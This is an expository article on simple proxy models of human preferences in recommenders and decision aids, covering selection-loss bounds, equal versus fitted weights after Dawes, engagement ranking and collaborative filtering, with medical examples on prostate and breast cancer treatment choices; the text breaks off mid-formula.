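# Simple proxy models of human preferences in recommendation and decision support: when their errors are tolerable and when they cause harm

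## What a preference proxy is and how its errors are counted

A preference proxy is a simple measurable quantity that stands in for what a person values when a person or program scores options or chooses among them. Recommender systems, which fill a film service's home page or a social media feed, use proxies because they cannot directly observe what their users care about. Many decision aids, which help people compare cars, pension plans or medical treatments, also use proxies, as does a doctor who guesses what a patient would want. All of these are wrong some of the time, and the dispute is over how wrong a proxy can be before it should no longer guide the choice.

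How much harm a wrong guess does depends a good deal on the choice. For example, a streaming service might notice that people with viewing habits like Anna's enjoyed a certain thriller and put it at the top of her screen. If the guess is bad, she loses an evening, or ten minutes if she gives up early.

Suppose a man has prostate cancer that has not spread, and his doctor suggests what most men in his position have wanted. This is the same kind of proxy, the average wish of similar people, but the stakes are much higher. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ProtecT trial, which randomly assigned 1,643 men to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. After a median of 15 years, prostate cancer had killed 3.1%, 2.2% and 2.9% of the three groups respectively, a difference that chance could easily produce. The cancer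 had spread in 9.4% of the monitored men, against 4.7% after surgery and 5.0% after radiotherapy. However, the treatments have urinary, sexual and bowel side effects. Monitoring in the trial relied mainly on a blood test, without today's MRI scans, so the figures do not apply directly to a man diagnosed now. The best option for this patient depends on how he weighs the risk of spread against the side effects, and other men's wishes are weak evidence about that.

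### The kinds of proxy

Most proxies belong to one of five kinds.

- A rating is a mark that people give to something they have tried, such as stars for a restaurant. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* is the company's notice that it was swapping a five-star scale for a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down.
- An engagement signal is a recorded piece of behaviour, such as a click, a share or the minutes someone spent on a video. Most recommenders have some form of engagement at their core, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey written partly by practitioners, though they take many other signals into account as well.
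- A weighted attribute score multiplies each feature of an option by its importance and adds up the results. The Automobile Club of Southern California scored cars this way on 11 attributes, an example that comes from McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*.
- A questionnaire category files a person under a type, and everyone of that type gets the same advice. A bank asks a new investor six questions and labels her "cautious".
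- An average of similar people predicts one person's wish from the wishes of others who resemble them. The row of books that "customers also bought" is the familiar case.

Working systems mix these. YouTube describes a measure called "valued watchtime", which counts the time spent on a video only if the viewer rates it four or five stars in a survey. Not everyone answers the surveys, so the company trained a model to predict the missing ratings. For viewers who don't answer, the engagement signal (time spent) counts only if the predicted rating is high enough.

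### True value, score and selection loss

The true value of an option $a$, written $U(a)$, is how good the option is for the person by the standard that the proxy ought to track. People disagree about what that standard should be. For a film, it could be pleasure while watching or being glad the next morning to have watched it, and a film can provide one without the other. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), which presents a mathematical model of media consumption, starts from the observation that people often make choices in the moment that are inconsistent with what they want.

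Nobody can measure $U$ directly, whichever standard one adopts. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on inferring preferences from behaviour, stress that human values "are never directly observed". Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, likewise treat a tweet's value to a user as a hidden variable, for which a retweet, a reply and a click are evidence of differing strength. Social scientists treat "quality of life" in much the same way.

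Write $V(a)$ for the score that the proxy gives to option $a$. Let $a^*$ be the option with the highest true value among those available, and $\hat a$ the option with the highest score. The selection loss is

$$L = U(a^*) - U(\hat a),$$

the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the one that the proxy selects. It is zero when the proxy picks the best option and can never fall below zero. The error tolerance, $\tau$, is the largest selection loss that is acceptable in a given decision. A proxy is good enough for that decision when $L \le \tau$.

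This way of counting errors judges a proxy by the option it picks rather than by the accuracy of its scores. A proxy that marks every film three points too low still picks the best film, even though all of its scores are badly wrong. But a single inflated score in an otherwise perfect list can lead it to pick a worse film. McClelland made this distinction in 1978, arguing against colleagues who judged weighted scores by how well they correlated with a person's real evaluations. Correlation suits someone who wants to predict the evaluation of every option, but someone buying one car needs to know how good the selected car is. McClelland proposed measuring that as a share of the best attainable value.

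### The basic guarantee

There is a simple link between errors in the scores and loss in the choice. Suppose that no score is off by more than some amount $e$, so that $|U(a) - V(a)| \le e$ for every option $a$. Then

$$U(a^*) \;\le\; V(a^*) + e \;\le\; V(\hat a) + e \;\le\; U(\hat a) + 2e.$$

The first step holds because the score of the best option is at most $e$ too low. The second holds because the proxy selected $\hat a$, so no option scores higher. The third holds because the score of $\hat a$ is at most $e$ too high. Subtracting $U(\hat a)$ from both ends leaves $L \le 2e$. Keeping every score within $\tau/2$ of its true value is therefore enough to keep $L$ within a tolerance of $\tau$.

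The result is elementary, and machine-learning papers prove it in passing. *COBALT* (2026), on training models to write code over several turns, derives it line by line. *MMLA* (2026), on a learning architecture with memory, adds the corollary that if the best option is better than every other option by more than $2e$, the proxy picks it and there is no loss.

Three films show the guarantee at work.

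| Film | True value $U$ | Score $V$ | Error $V - U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Second | 7.5 | 7 | −0.5 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | +1 |

The proxy picks the second film. The viewer gets 7.5 when 8 was available, so the selection loss is 0.5, even though the proxy's score for the first film is wrong by 2. That is the largest error, so the guaranteed limit on the loss is 4.

Why is the real loss so much smaller? Part of the answer is that most errors never touch the choice. A lemma in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each option its own error bound and shows that the loss is at most the bound for the best option plus the bound for the selected one. Here that comes to 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. One can also account for the loss exactly:

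$$L = [U(a^*) - V(a^*)] + [V(a^*) - V(\hat a)] + [V(\hat a) - U(\hat a)] = 2 - 1 - 0.5 = 0.5.$$

The proxy underrated the best film by 2 points, but the second film's 1-point lead in the scores and its own half-point underrating offset most of that. The error on the third film does not affect the loss. Only underrating the best option or overrating the selected one can cause a loss. When both errors are as large as possible, the loss can reach the guaranteed limit. For example, if films worth 8 and 4 both score 6, each error is 2 points, and choosing the worse film loses the full 4 points.

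The condition has to hold for every option, not just on average. Suppose the best of 100 films is worth 8, and the proxy scores 99 of the films correctly but gives a 9 to a film worth 2. Its average error is only 0.07, yet it recommends the film worth 2, for a loss of 6. *MMLA* likewise warns that an average error on validation data does not establish the bound in its theorem. The problem grows with the length of the list, because choosing the highest score tends to select options whose scores are too high.

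The number $e$ is meaningful only if $U$ and $V$ are on the same scale, and minutes watched are not on the same scale as enjoyment out of ten. Since the choice depends only on the order of the scores, we can transform $V$ in any way that keeps the order and apply the guarantee to the version with the smallest $e$.

### Random and systematic error

The guarantee holds wherever the errors come from, but reducing them requires knowing their source. Random errors have no pattern. For example, a viewer might tap the wrong star or rate a comedy after a bad day at work. These errors make some ratings too high and others too low, so they tend to cancel out in the average as data accumulate. If they are independent, the average of 100 ratings has a tenth of the typical error of one rating.

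Systematic error goes in the same direction every time for some class of options or people, and more data of the same kind do not reduce it. Milli and colleagues give three ways in which engagement overstates value: a user may reply to a post out of anger, click on an item only to find out what it is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. Collecting more angry replies does not make them better evidence that people value the post.

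Human guesses can be just as biased. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), an article in the medical journal BMJ, reports that doctors believed 71% of patients with breast cancer rated keeping the breast as a top priority, while the figure among patients was 7%. Polling more doctors would have measured their average guess more precisely without correcting this error.

Systematic errors do harm when they differ between the options being compared, as when outrage inflates one post's score but not another's. A proxy that scores every film three points too low is also systematically wrong, but this does no harm because the error cancels out when the films are compared.

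### What sets the tolerance

McClelland thought there could be no general rule for how large a loss is tolerable. He wrote that losing 5% of the attainable value might be too much when a decision involves great expense or the health and safety of many people. But even a 20% loss might not matter when the measurements of the options are very unreliable, because the model already contains so much other error. Besides the stakes, three features of a decision raise or lower the tolerable loss.

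One factor is whether the person can undo the choice. Structured surveillance of low-risk prostate cancer, a modern form of the monitoring in ProtecT, keeps later treatment open. In a cohort of 2,155 men that Rodríguez-Parras and colleagues describe, an estimated 49% had treatment within ten years, while 0.1% died of the disease. The cancer can spread during surveillance, but a man who dislikes living with surveillance can still choose an operation. Removal of the prostate cannot be reversed. Of 3,408 men who answered a German survey an average of 16.5 years after that operation, 373 (10.9%) regretted the decision, according to *Prevalence and determinants of decision regret in long-term prostate cancer survivors*. Regret is a loose measure of selection loss, because a man may regret a sound choice that turned out badly or make peace with a poor one.

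Selection losses are never negative, so they add up over repeated choices, even when the errors in the scores are purely random. Half a point lost on each of 300 evenings a year comes to 150 points, so a service that would be harmless if used once may need a tighter tolerance if used daily. But 300 evenings also provide 300 chances to notice a mistake and correct the proxy, which a person choosing a cancer treatment does not get.

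Being able to refuse a recommendation limits the harm from a bad one. A viewer who recognises a dud from its description loses a few seconds, and Netflix says that viewers can ask it to stop suggesting a title by giving it a thumbs-down. Twitter had a similar button, "See less often". But refusal protects only people who spot the error in time, and it doesn't show them the better options they missed. In the model in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), users can always reject all the recommendations for an outside option, but they can still lose a significant amount of utility when recommendations are ranked by engagement.

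In medicine, a patient may not discover the error until it is too late to refuse the treatment. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* gives the example of Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure and breast cancer who accepts her doctor's advice to have a mastectomy. Afterwards she talks to a friend who chose hormone therapy, and realises that she would have chosen it too. The diagnosis was correct and the operation went well, so the hospital's records show no mistake.

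How much a proxy's errors matter also depends on what it replaces. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* suggests that where people's preferences are unsettled or inconsistent, a system that does at least as well as a human would be acceptable. By that standard, a crude proxy could improve on a doctor who is off by 64 percentage points. The same page concedes that the standard may be too low for machines whose plans go far beyond what people could devise.

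### Four views

Four positions on whether proxies are good enough in practice have serious support. They differ mainly on which errors to expect and how much those errors affect the choice.

- Rough weights are good enough: once a score contains the right attributes, pointing in the right direction, even equal weights will usually select an option close to the best.
- Behaviour is a good enough guide for recommendations: what people click, watch and come back to is plentiful evidence of what they like, and a bad suggestion costs them little.
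- Behaviour cannot stand in for what people value: the same action is compatible with very different values, so a system can predict what people do and remain wrong about what they want.
- An incomplete proxy fails under hard optimisation: the more widely a system searches for high scores, the more likely it is to sacrifice whatever the score leaves out.

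## The case that rough weights are good enough

This view grew out of a dispute about expert judgment. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed roughly 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions about patients with those of statistical formulas. In every study the formula predicted at least as well as the clinicians, as Robyn Dawes recounts in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). The formulas multiplied a few scores by weights that statisticians had fitted to past cases, then added the results. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan later replaced the fitted weights with random ones, and on average the formulas still predicted at least as well as the experts.

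If the result carries over to recommendations, a proxy can do without knowing how much each feature matters to a person.

### Choosing attributes and combining them

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) defines a proper linear model as a weighted sum whose weights best predict some outcome. Multiple regression is the usual way to find those weights. An improper model gets its weights from another source, such as intuition, a random number generator or a decision to make them all equal. Equal or random weights make sense only if the attributes are first standardised, that is, expressed in standard deviations from their averages. Otherwise an exam score that runs from 500 to 800 would affect the total far more than a grade average that runs from 3 to 4.

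Dawes argues that such a crude sum can beat a trained person because experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. Coding here means turning what they see into numbers that count for or against the outcome. In a study by Einhorn, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died, and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the coded features did predict survival when combined in a regression.

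Admissions decisions show why exact weights are hard to set. Suppose one applicant has an exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Most judges would agree that better grades can make up for a lower exam score. But few know how widely either number varies among applicants or how well it predicts success, so they have little basis for deciding how many exam points a given difference in grades should offset.

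A weighted sum works well when more of each attribute goes with a better outcome whatever the values of the others, even if the true relationship is curved. Dawes and Rorer ran computer simulations of curved relationships that met this condition, and weighted sums approximated them closely. Measurement error also brings the best model closer to a weighted sum. For example, an outcome may be good only if two attributes both pass a threshold, which is about as far from a sum as a relationship meeting this condition can get. The best line dividing good outcomes from bad then has a sharp corner, but noise in the measurements rounds off the corner, and the line starts to look straight.

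### Random weights against experts

Dawes's 1979 paper brings together five comparisons.

- Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, of varying experience, predicted whether 861 psychiatric patients would be diagnosed as neurotic or psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire.
- Eighty graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 other students from 10 measures, such as test scores, college grades and ratings by peers.
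- Forty-one students at the University of Oregon made predictions about the same 90 people.
- An admissions committee at Oregon rated applicants, and the faculty rated 111 of those admitted some years later. The formulas used exam scores, college grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college.
- Participants in a laboratory estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness, when the experimenters had set the value by a formula that multiplied these properties in pairs.

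The figures are correlations with the actual outcome, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 no better than chance.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
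| Grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Value of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

Equal weights beat the judges in every row. Fitted weights had a clear advantage only for the psychiatric patients, by far the largest sample. The five rows are a little weaker as evidence than they appear, because the two rows on grades cover the same 90 students, and Dawes could compare the admissions committee with the faculty on only 23 of the 111 people.

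To build one of these "models of the judges", a researcher finds the weights that best reproduce a judge's own predictions, then uses those weights in place of the judge. Psychologists call this bootstrapping. It requires no data on outcomes, and the model usually predicts better than the judge. It did so for all 80 of the Illinois students and for 26 of the 29 psychologists.

In 1971 Dawes thought he knew why a model of a judge could predict better than the judge. He argued that judges follow sound principles but apply them inconsistently, because of tiredness, a headache or an unusually strong previous application, and that the model captures the principles without the inconsistency. A year later he wrote "I was wrong", after a research assistant had, at his request, built 10,000 models for each data set with random weights, fixing only the direction of each attribute. On average these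 did about as well as the models of the judges, so the judges' particular weights seemed to contribute little beyond the right signs.

In one apparent exception, Libby asked 43 loan officers to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, compared with 72% for the models of their judgments. But several of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they modeled. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

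A more recent test suggests that consistency matters a great deal. In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) compared experts with random weights on three sets of hiring decisions covering 847 people. Random weights reliably outperformed the experts as long as the weights stayed the same for every applicant. In two of the three samples, the experts did no better than expected from completely random weights. Yu and Kuncel conclude that employers should either control how consistently experts judge or average the judgments of several experts.

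### Why equal weights beat random ones

The advantage of equal over random weights has a mathematical explanation, which Dawes gives in a footnote. Let $x_1, \dots, x_k$ be standardised attributes, let $r_i$ be the correlation of $x_i$ with the outcome $y$, and let $\bar r$ be the average of these correlations. Write $\bar\rho$ for the average correlation between pairs of attributes. The sum $S = x_1 + \dots + x_k$ has covariance $k\bar r$ with the standardised outcome. Its variance is $k$, one for each attribute, plus $k(k-1)\bar\rho$ for the pairs. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the sum gives

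$$\operatorname{corr}(S, y) = \frac{k\bar r}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\bar\rho}}.$$

If three attributes each correlate .3 with the outcome and .2 with one another, their sum correlates $0.9 / \sqrt{3 + 6 \times 0.2} = 0.9 / \sqrt{4.2} \approx .44$ with the outcome. The sum predicts the outcome better than any single attribute does because the parts of the attributes that are unrelated to the outcome partly cancel.

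Since $\bar\rho$ cannot exceed 1, the denominator cannot exceed $k$. When $\bar r$ is positive, the correlation of the sum is therefore at least $\bar r$, and it is higher unless the attributes are perfectly correlated. So an average of several predictors does better than those predictors do on average.

The last step is to apply this to the random models. Each model's score correlates positively with the outcome, so we can treat 10,000 models as 10,000 predictors and average their standardised scores. No attribute gets more weight than another on average, so the averaged score is the equal-weights sum, exactly when every pair of attributes is equally correlated and approximately otherwise. Equal weights must therefore beat the typical random model, though some random models will still do better because their weights happen to be near the best ones.

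### The flat maximum

Suppose we change the weights in the three-attribute example, where equal weights happen to be the best possible.

| Weights | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | .44 |
| 2, 1, 1 | .42 |
| 3, 1, 0 | .36 |
| 1, 1, −1 | .19 |

Doubling one weight hardly affects a model's accuracy, and even tripling one and dropping another preserves most of it. Decision theorists call this a flat maximum because accuracy changes little as the weights move away from their best values. But counting one attribute in the wrong direction removes more than half of the accuracy.

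Dawes gives a more extreme example. If $x$ and $y$ are uncorrelated attributes, the scores $x + 2y$ and $2x + y$ reverse their relative importance but still correlate .80 with each other. If the attributes themselves correlate .5, the scores correlate .93. The choice of weights matters less when desirable attributes tend to occur together and more when they trade off against each other. Dawes says that this agreement between scores seems to hold generally only as long as the attributes are not negatively correlated.

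Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to estimate the general loss in explained variance from using equal weights. He assumed uncorrelated attributes whose true weights are uniformly distributed between .25 and .75, and replaced them all with .5. The loss per attribute is then the average squared difference between its true weight and .5, which is 1/48, or about 2% of the variance in the outcome. (Wainer prints 1/96, but his integral omits the density of the distribution, which is 2.) With three attributes, the loss is about 6% of the variance, when the best weights would explain about 81% of it.

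He adds, correctly, that the result holds for any interval of the same width, but the same loss matters more when the true weights are smaller. If they lie between 0 and .5, equal weights still lose 1/48 of the variance per attribute, but the average attribute now explains only 1/12 of it. Equal weights therefore lose a quarter of the variance that the best weights could explain. The correlation drops by about 13%, which a film service could tolerate but a hospital might not.

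Wainer recommends scoring every attribute so that higher values are better, discarding any whose direction is unclear, putting the rest on a common scale, and adding them up.

### When fitted weights overtake equal ones

So far, equal weights have been compared with the best possible weights. In practice nobody knows the best weights, so analysts have to estimate them from a sample. Regression fits random variation in the sample along with the real pattern, and a few extreme cases can greatly distort its weights. Equal weights avoid both problems because they aren't estimated from the sample.

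Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe this in terms of a standard result from statistics:

$$\text{total error} = (\text{bias})^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

Bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average, across all the samples it might have been given. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. An artificial temperature pattern that follows a cubic curve illustrates the tradeoff between bias and variance. Given 30 noisy observations, a quadratic curve predicts new temperatures better than a degree-10 polynomial, even though only the degree-10 polynomial can match the true shape, because the more flexible curve also fits the noise.

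The same trade decides when it is worth estimating weights. Equal weights have a fixed bias: say they lose a share $B$ of the outcome's variance compared with the true best weights. Fitting $k$ weights to $n$ cases adds an error of roughly $\sigma^2 k/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the share of variance that even the best weights leave unexplained. Fitted weights therefore win when

$$\frac{n}{k} > \frac{\sigma^2}{B}.$$

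If the attributes leave 75% of the variance unexplained and equal weights lose 5%, regression weights start to beat equal weights at 15 cases per attribute. This rough calculation agrees with the rule Dawes takes from simulations, that a regression may need as many as 15 or 20 cases per attribute. It also fits his table, where equal weights won in the study of grades, with 9 students per attribute, and lost badly in the psychiatric study, with 78 patients per attribute.

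According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, Einhorn and Hogarth reached similar conclusions in 1975. They found that equal weights did well when the attributes explained at most half of the variance, when there were no more than ten cases per attribute, and when the attributes were correlated. If a large sample showed that the true weights were unequal, Wainer would still defend equal weights because the loss is small, but Einhorn and Hogarth would not.

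Newman (1977), in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, thought these conditions were rare. He compared regression with equal weights on artificial data whose true weights were known. Regression made smaller errors except when all the true weights were positive and fairly similar and the sample was under about 50. However, he deliberately included attributes whose weights change sign once others enter the sum, and Wainer's recipe is to look for these attributes and deal with them first.

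Newman's more useful finding may be that ridge regression did better than ordinary regression in all his studies. Ridge regression adds a small positive number to the diagonal of the table of correlations between attributes before solving for the weights, which keeps the weights from becoming extreme. A designer with only a little data can therefore use it without fully trusting it.

For recommenders, the small-sample argument for equal weights applies mostly to new users. Fitting ten weights to a subscriber who has rated 30 films leaves three ratings per weight, which is far too few. The argument doesn't apply to a company that pools the behaviour of millions of people, though because of the flat maximum, different reasonable sets of weights may still perform about equally well.

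### Rules that ignore most of the attributes

Dawes's comparison was slightly unfair because researchers tested regression on new cases but did not test equal weights the same way. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999 with 20 data sets from psychology, biology, economics and sociology. Each task was to choose which of two things scored higher, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the known cases better, but equal weights were more accurate on average for new ones.

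An even simpler rule, called take-the-best, beat both. It goes through yes-or-no attributes, or cues, one at a time, for example to judge which of two cities is larger.

1. Rank the cues by validity, which is the share of correct answers a cue gives among the pairs where it gives any answer at all.
2. Go down the list until a cue distinguishes the two cities, such as a football team in the top league that only one of them has.
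3. Choose the city that this cue favours and ignore everything else.

Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for the other two methods. Gigerenzer and Brighton say that when they asked audiences of decision theorists to guess how it would do, the experienced ones expected it to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression. When Brighton tested methods on new cases from the city problem, take-the-best also predicted better than a neural network and several other machine-learning methods at every sample size.

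Take-the-best succeeds because it has low variance. It ranks each cue without considering how the cues depend on one another. When the researchers took those dependencies into account, accuracy on the city problem fell to the level of the more complex methods. But in an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues of steeply declining importance, the version that accounted for dependencies was more accurate, even though take-the-best had no bias there. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore treat each simple rule as suited to a particular kind of environment.

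*Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) challenges the claim that most people rely on such rules, but that does not affect how well the rules predict.

### Objections and replies

By 1979 Dawes had heard many objections, including one from Remus and Jenicke that correlation is the wrong measure because what matters is the harm done by mistakes, such as turning away a good student. Dawes replied that most social decisions pick the best few from a set, so they need a good ranking, which correlation measures well. This is his weakest reply, because, as McClelland pointed out, a score can rank most options well and still select a poor one.

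The data give little support to those who suspected that averaging over judges hides some excellent ones. Only 5 of the 29 psychologists beat equal weights, and none beat regression. None of the Illinois students beat equal weights. When critics said that the studies must have used the wrong experts, Dawes asked them to produce the right ones and complained that they had had 25 years to do so.

A dean doubted that the formula was accurate enough to matter. If it correlates .4 with later success and the committee .2, he wrote, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variance is better than explaining 4%, and that nobody had shown the other 84% to be predictable by any means. He thought people assumed a better method must exist because they wanted the future to be predictable.

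He also admitted that the outcomes in these studies, grades and diagnoses, are short-term and not very profound. Results could differ for a lifetime's achievement, but he saw no reason why intuition should hold up better than a formula as the outcome gets further away. It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on those who favor intuition, though his argument leaves the long-term case untested.

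The ethical objection is that judging people by numbers is dehumanising. Dawes had overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her without an interview, and so could not tell what she was like. He replied that the department could not have told from an interview either. A grade average records three and a half years of work, which seems a fairer basis for a decision than half an hour's conversation. Making an exception for one applicant's special talent also means rejecting someone with a higher score, who might have had a talent that nobody looked for. Dawes argued that if adding a few numbers serves people best, using any other method cheats them.

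### Predicting an outcome and representing a value

All this evidence comes from cases with an outcome to check against, such as a grade or a bankruptcy. Preferences often have no such outcome. Dawes thought this made equal weights more useful, because nobody can run a regression without an outcome. His example was choosing graduate students for "professional self-actualization", which nobody can measure and which would take decades to show. It probably goes with intelligence and past achievement, though, and we can add up measures of these rather than combine them by intuition, which people do badly. Similarly, Denver's policymakers chose a new police bullet by weighting three considerations equally when they could not agree on the weights.

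The same mathematics applies to preferences. Suppose a car buyer's true value is a weighted sum in which price counts three times as much as comfort and looks don't count. If the three are uncorrelated, a score that weights them equally still correlates .73 with the buyer's true value.

But the assumption that we know which direction of each attribute is better is harder to meet in recommendation. Everyone on an admissions committee wants higher grades, while one viewer likes long, violent films and another wants neither length nor violence. Following Wainer's recipe would mean discarding length and violence because their direction is unclear, even though they may be what distinguishes one viewer's taste from another's.

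Dawes comes closest to testing a proxy for something people value in a study of marriage. He and a colleague predicted how happy couples were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. Among 27 people at Oregon, this difference correlated .40 with their own happiness ratings, although neither number alone was a significant predictor. Thornton later found a correlation of .81 in 28 couples in Texas, but he asked for the ratings after the couples had kept their records. One participant decided to divorce after seeing how the counts compared, so the higher correlation may partly reflect what people learned about their marriages from keeping the records.

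Models built from a person's own decisions have a similar problem. When a model of a loan officer disagrees with the officer, whether the firm later goes bankrupt shows which was right. But suppose a film service fits weights to Anna's past ratings, and she then turns down the film at the top of the list. She may be tired, in which case the model represents her taste better than tonight's choice does. Or she may care about something the model leaves out. No later event settles which explanation is right, and the service has only more of her choices as evidence.

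## The case that behaviour is a good enough guide for recommendations

A film service may have only choices as evidence of what Anna likes, but it has hundreds of hers and billions of other people's. Defenders of engagement ranking think this is enough, because the service only needs to find a few titles, among several thousand, that she would enjoy tonight. It doesn't need to learn what she values in life, and if its suggestions are wrong, she can scroll past them.

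### From recorded behaviour to a ranked list

Engagement ranking works in five steps.

1. The service logs what people do with each item it shows them, such as whether they click, reply or scroll past.
2. A model uses these logs to predict how likely a given person is to take each action on each new item.
3. The service multiplies each probability by a weight for that action. Actions that suggest dislike, such as hiding a post, can have negative weights.
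4. It adds up the results to get a score for the item.
5. It sorts the items by score and puts the highest first.

If $p_k(a)$ is the predicted probability of action $k$ on item $a$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that action, the score is

$$V(a) = w_1 p_1(a) + w_2 p_2(a) + \dots + w_m p_m(a).$$

This is a weighted sum like the ones Dawes studied, except that the attributes are guesses about what the person will do. Suppose a social media feed has three posts for Anna, and its designers weight a like at 1, a reply at 5 and a share at 3.

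| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political argument | .10 | .12 | .04 | .82 |
| Friend's holiday photo | .40 | .04 | .00 | .60 |
| Recipe | .30 | .02 | .05 | .55 |

The argument comes first because 1 × .10 + 5 × .12 + 3 × .04 = .82. If the designers lower the weight of a reply from 5 to 1, the order reverses: the recipe scores .47, the photo .44 and the argument .34. The predictions about Anna are the same in both cases. The designers can estimate from logs how likely she is to reply, but someone still has to decide how much a reply should count.

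Netflix keeps revising its recommendation system. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, describe a batch of routine changes from early 2025 that included new weights on plays, viewing time and thumbs ratings. Netflix also ranks in stages, with one algorithm choosing and ordering the rows on the home page and others ordering the titles within each row.

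### Learning tastes from other people

The second step requires guessing what Anna will do with a film she has never seen. Cast and genre have traditionally been poor predictors of which films people watch, according to Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. Collaborative filtering instead relies on what other people did.

A film service can record viewing in a table with a row for each subscriber, a column for each film, and a mark wherever a subscriber watched a film. Item-based collaborative filtering compares the columns. If 5% of all subscribers watched a heist film, but 30% of those who watched Anna's favourite thriller also watched it, the two films probably appeal to the same people, so the service suggests the heist film to Anna. The same method can produce a shop's list of books that "customers also bought".

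Matrix factorisation compresses the table into a short list of numbers for each person and a list of the same length for each film. To predict how well a film suits a person, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. Say Anna's numbers are 0.9 and −0.4, a thriller's are 0.8 and 0.1, and a slow romance's are 0.2 and 0.9. The thriller scores 0.72 − 0.04 = 0.68, and the romance scores 0.18 − 0.36 = −0.18.

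A typical program starts with random values for these numbers, compares its predictions with the known cells, adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. A table of 2 million people and 7,000 titles has 14 billion cells, while 50 numbers for each person and 50 for each title come to about 100 million. That is too few to store the whole table, so to predict well the program has to find patterns that many people share.

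This means the designer doesn't have to know whether more violence is better or worse, as Wainer's recipe required for films. If violent films have something in common that affects who watches them, Anna's number for it can be negative and her neighbour's positive. The numbers can also capture similarities that nobody has labelled. Zielnicki and colleagues fitted a model of this family using only data on what people watched on Netflix, and the titles closest to *Despicable Me 4* included *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* and *Minions*.

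But people who behave alike may still value different things. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, give the example of two people who visit the same places but differ in how they weigh enjoyment of a place against the journey to it. Collaborative filtering would treat them as nearly identical, yet a suggestion on the far side of town might suit only one of them.

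### Why many small errors may be tolerable

Behaviour can be a good enough guide in practice partly because Anna can easily ignore a bad suggestion. She also sees many posters at once, so the service doesn't have to identify her favourite. Zielnicki and colleagues report that most Netflix users who choose from the recommendations do so within the first five titles of the first five rows. If each of those 25 titles had only a 10% chance of appealing to Anna, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 93%. Real suggestions are not independent, since a service that wrongly infers that Anna loves horror may fill whole rows with it, but a list can still be useful despite errors that would make a single recommendation useless.

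A second part of the defence is that noise matters less than it seems to. People are inconsistent even when they rate the same thing twice. Anna might give a film four stars in January and three in June without any change in her taste. Write each rating as $r = t + \varepsilon$, where $t$ is her lasting opinion of the film and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from lasting opinions:

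$$\kappa = \frac{\operatorname{var}(t)}{\operatorname{var}(t) + \operatorname{var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

If people rate the same films twice, with independent noise each time, the two sets of ratings have a correlation of $\kappa$. A model that predicted every true rating $t$ exactly would have a correlation of only $\sqrt\kappa$ with the recorded ratings, and no model can do better on new ratings.

If $\kappa$ is .64, the ceiling is .8, and a model that correlates .76 with the ratings correlates .76/.8 = .95 with people's lasting opinions. An engineer who looked only at the .76 would think the model had far more room for improvement than it does. Some of the inconsistency may reflect real changes in preference, though. If Anna likes comedies on Fridays and documentaries on Sundays, a model that takes the day into account can beat this ceiling, because part of what looked like noise was predictable.

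Noise also does less damage to choices than to scores. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) gives a formula for how much people gain, compared with having no information, when they all see the same ranking of $n$ options:

$$\text{gain} \approx (1-\rho)\,\sigma_q \sqrt{\kappa_q}\,\sqrt{2\ln n}.$$

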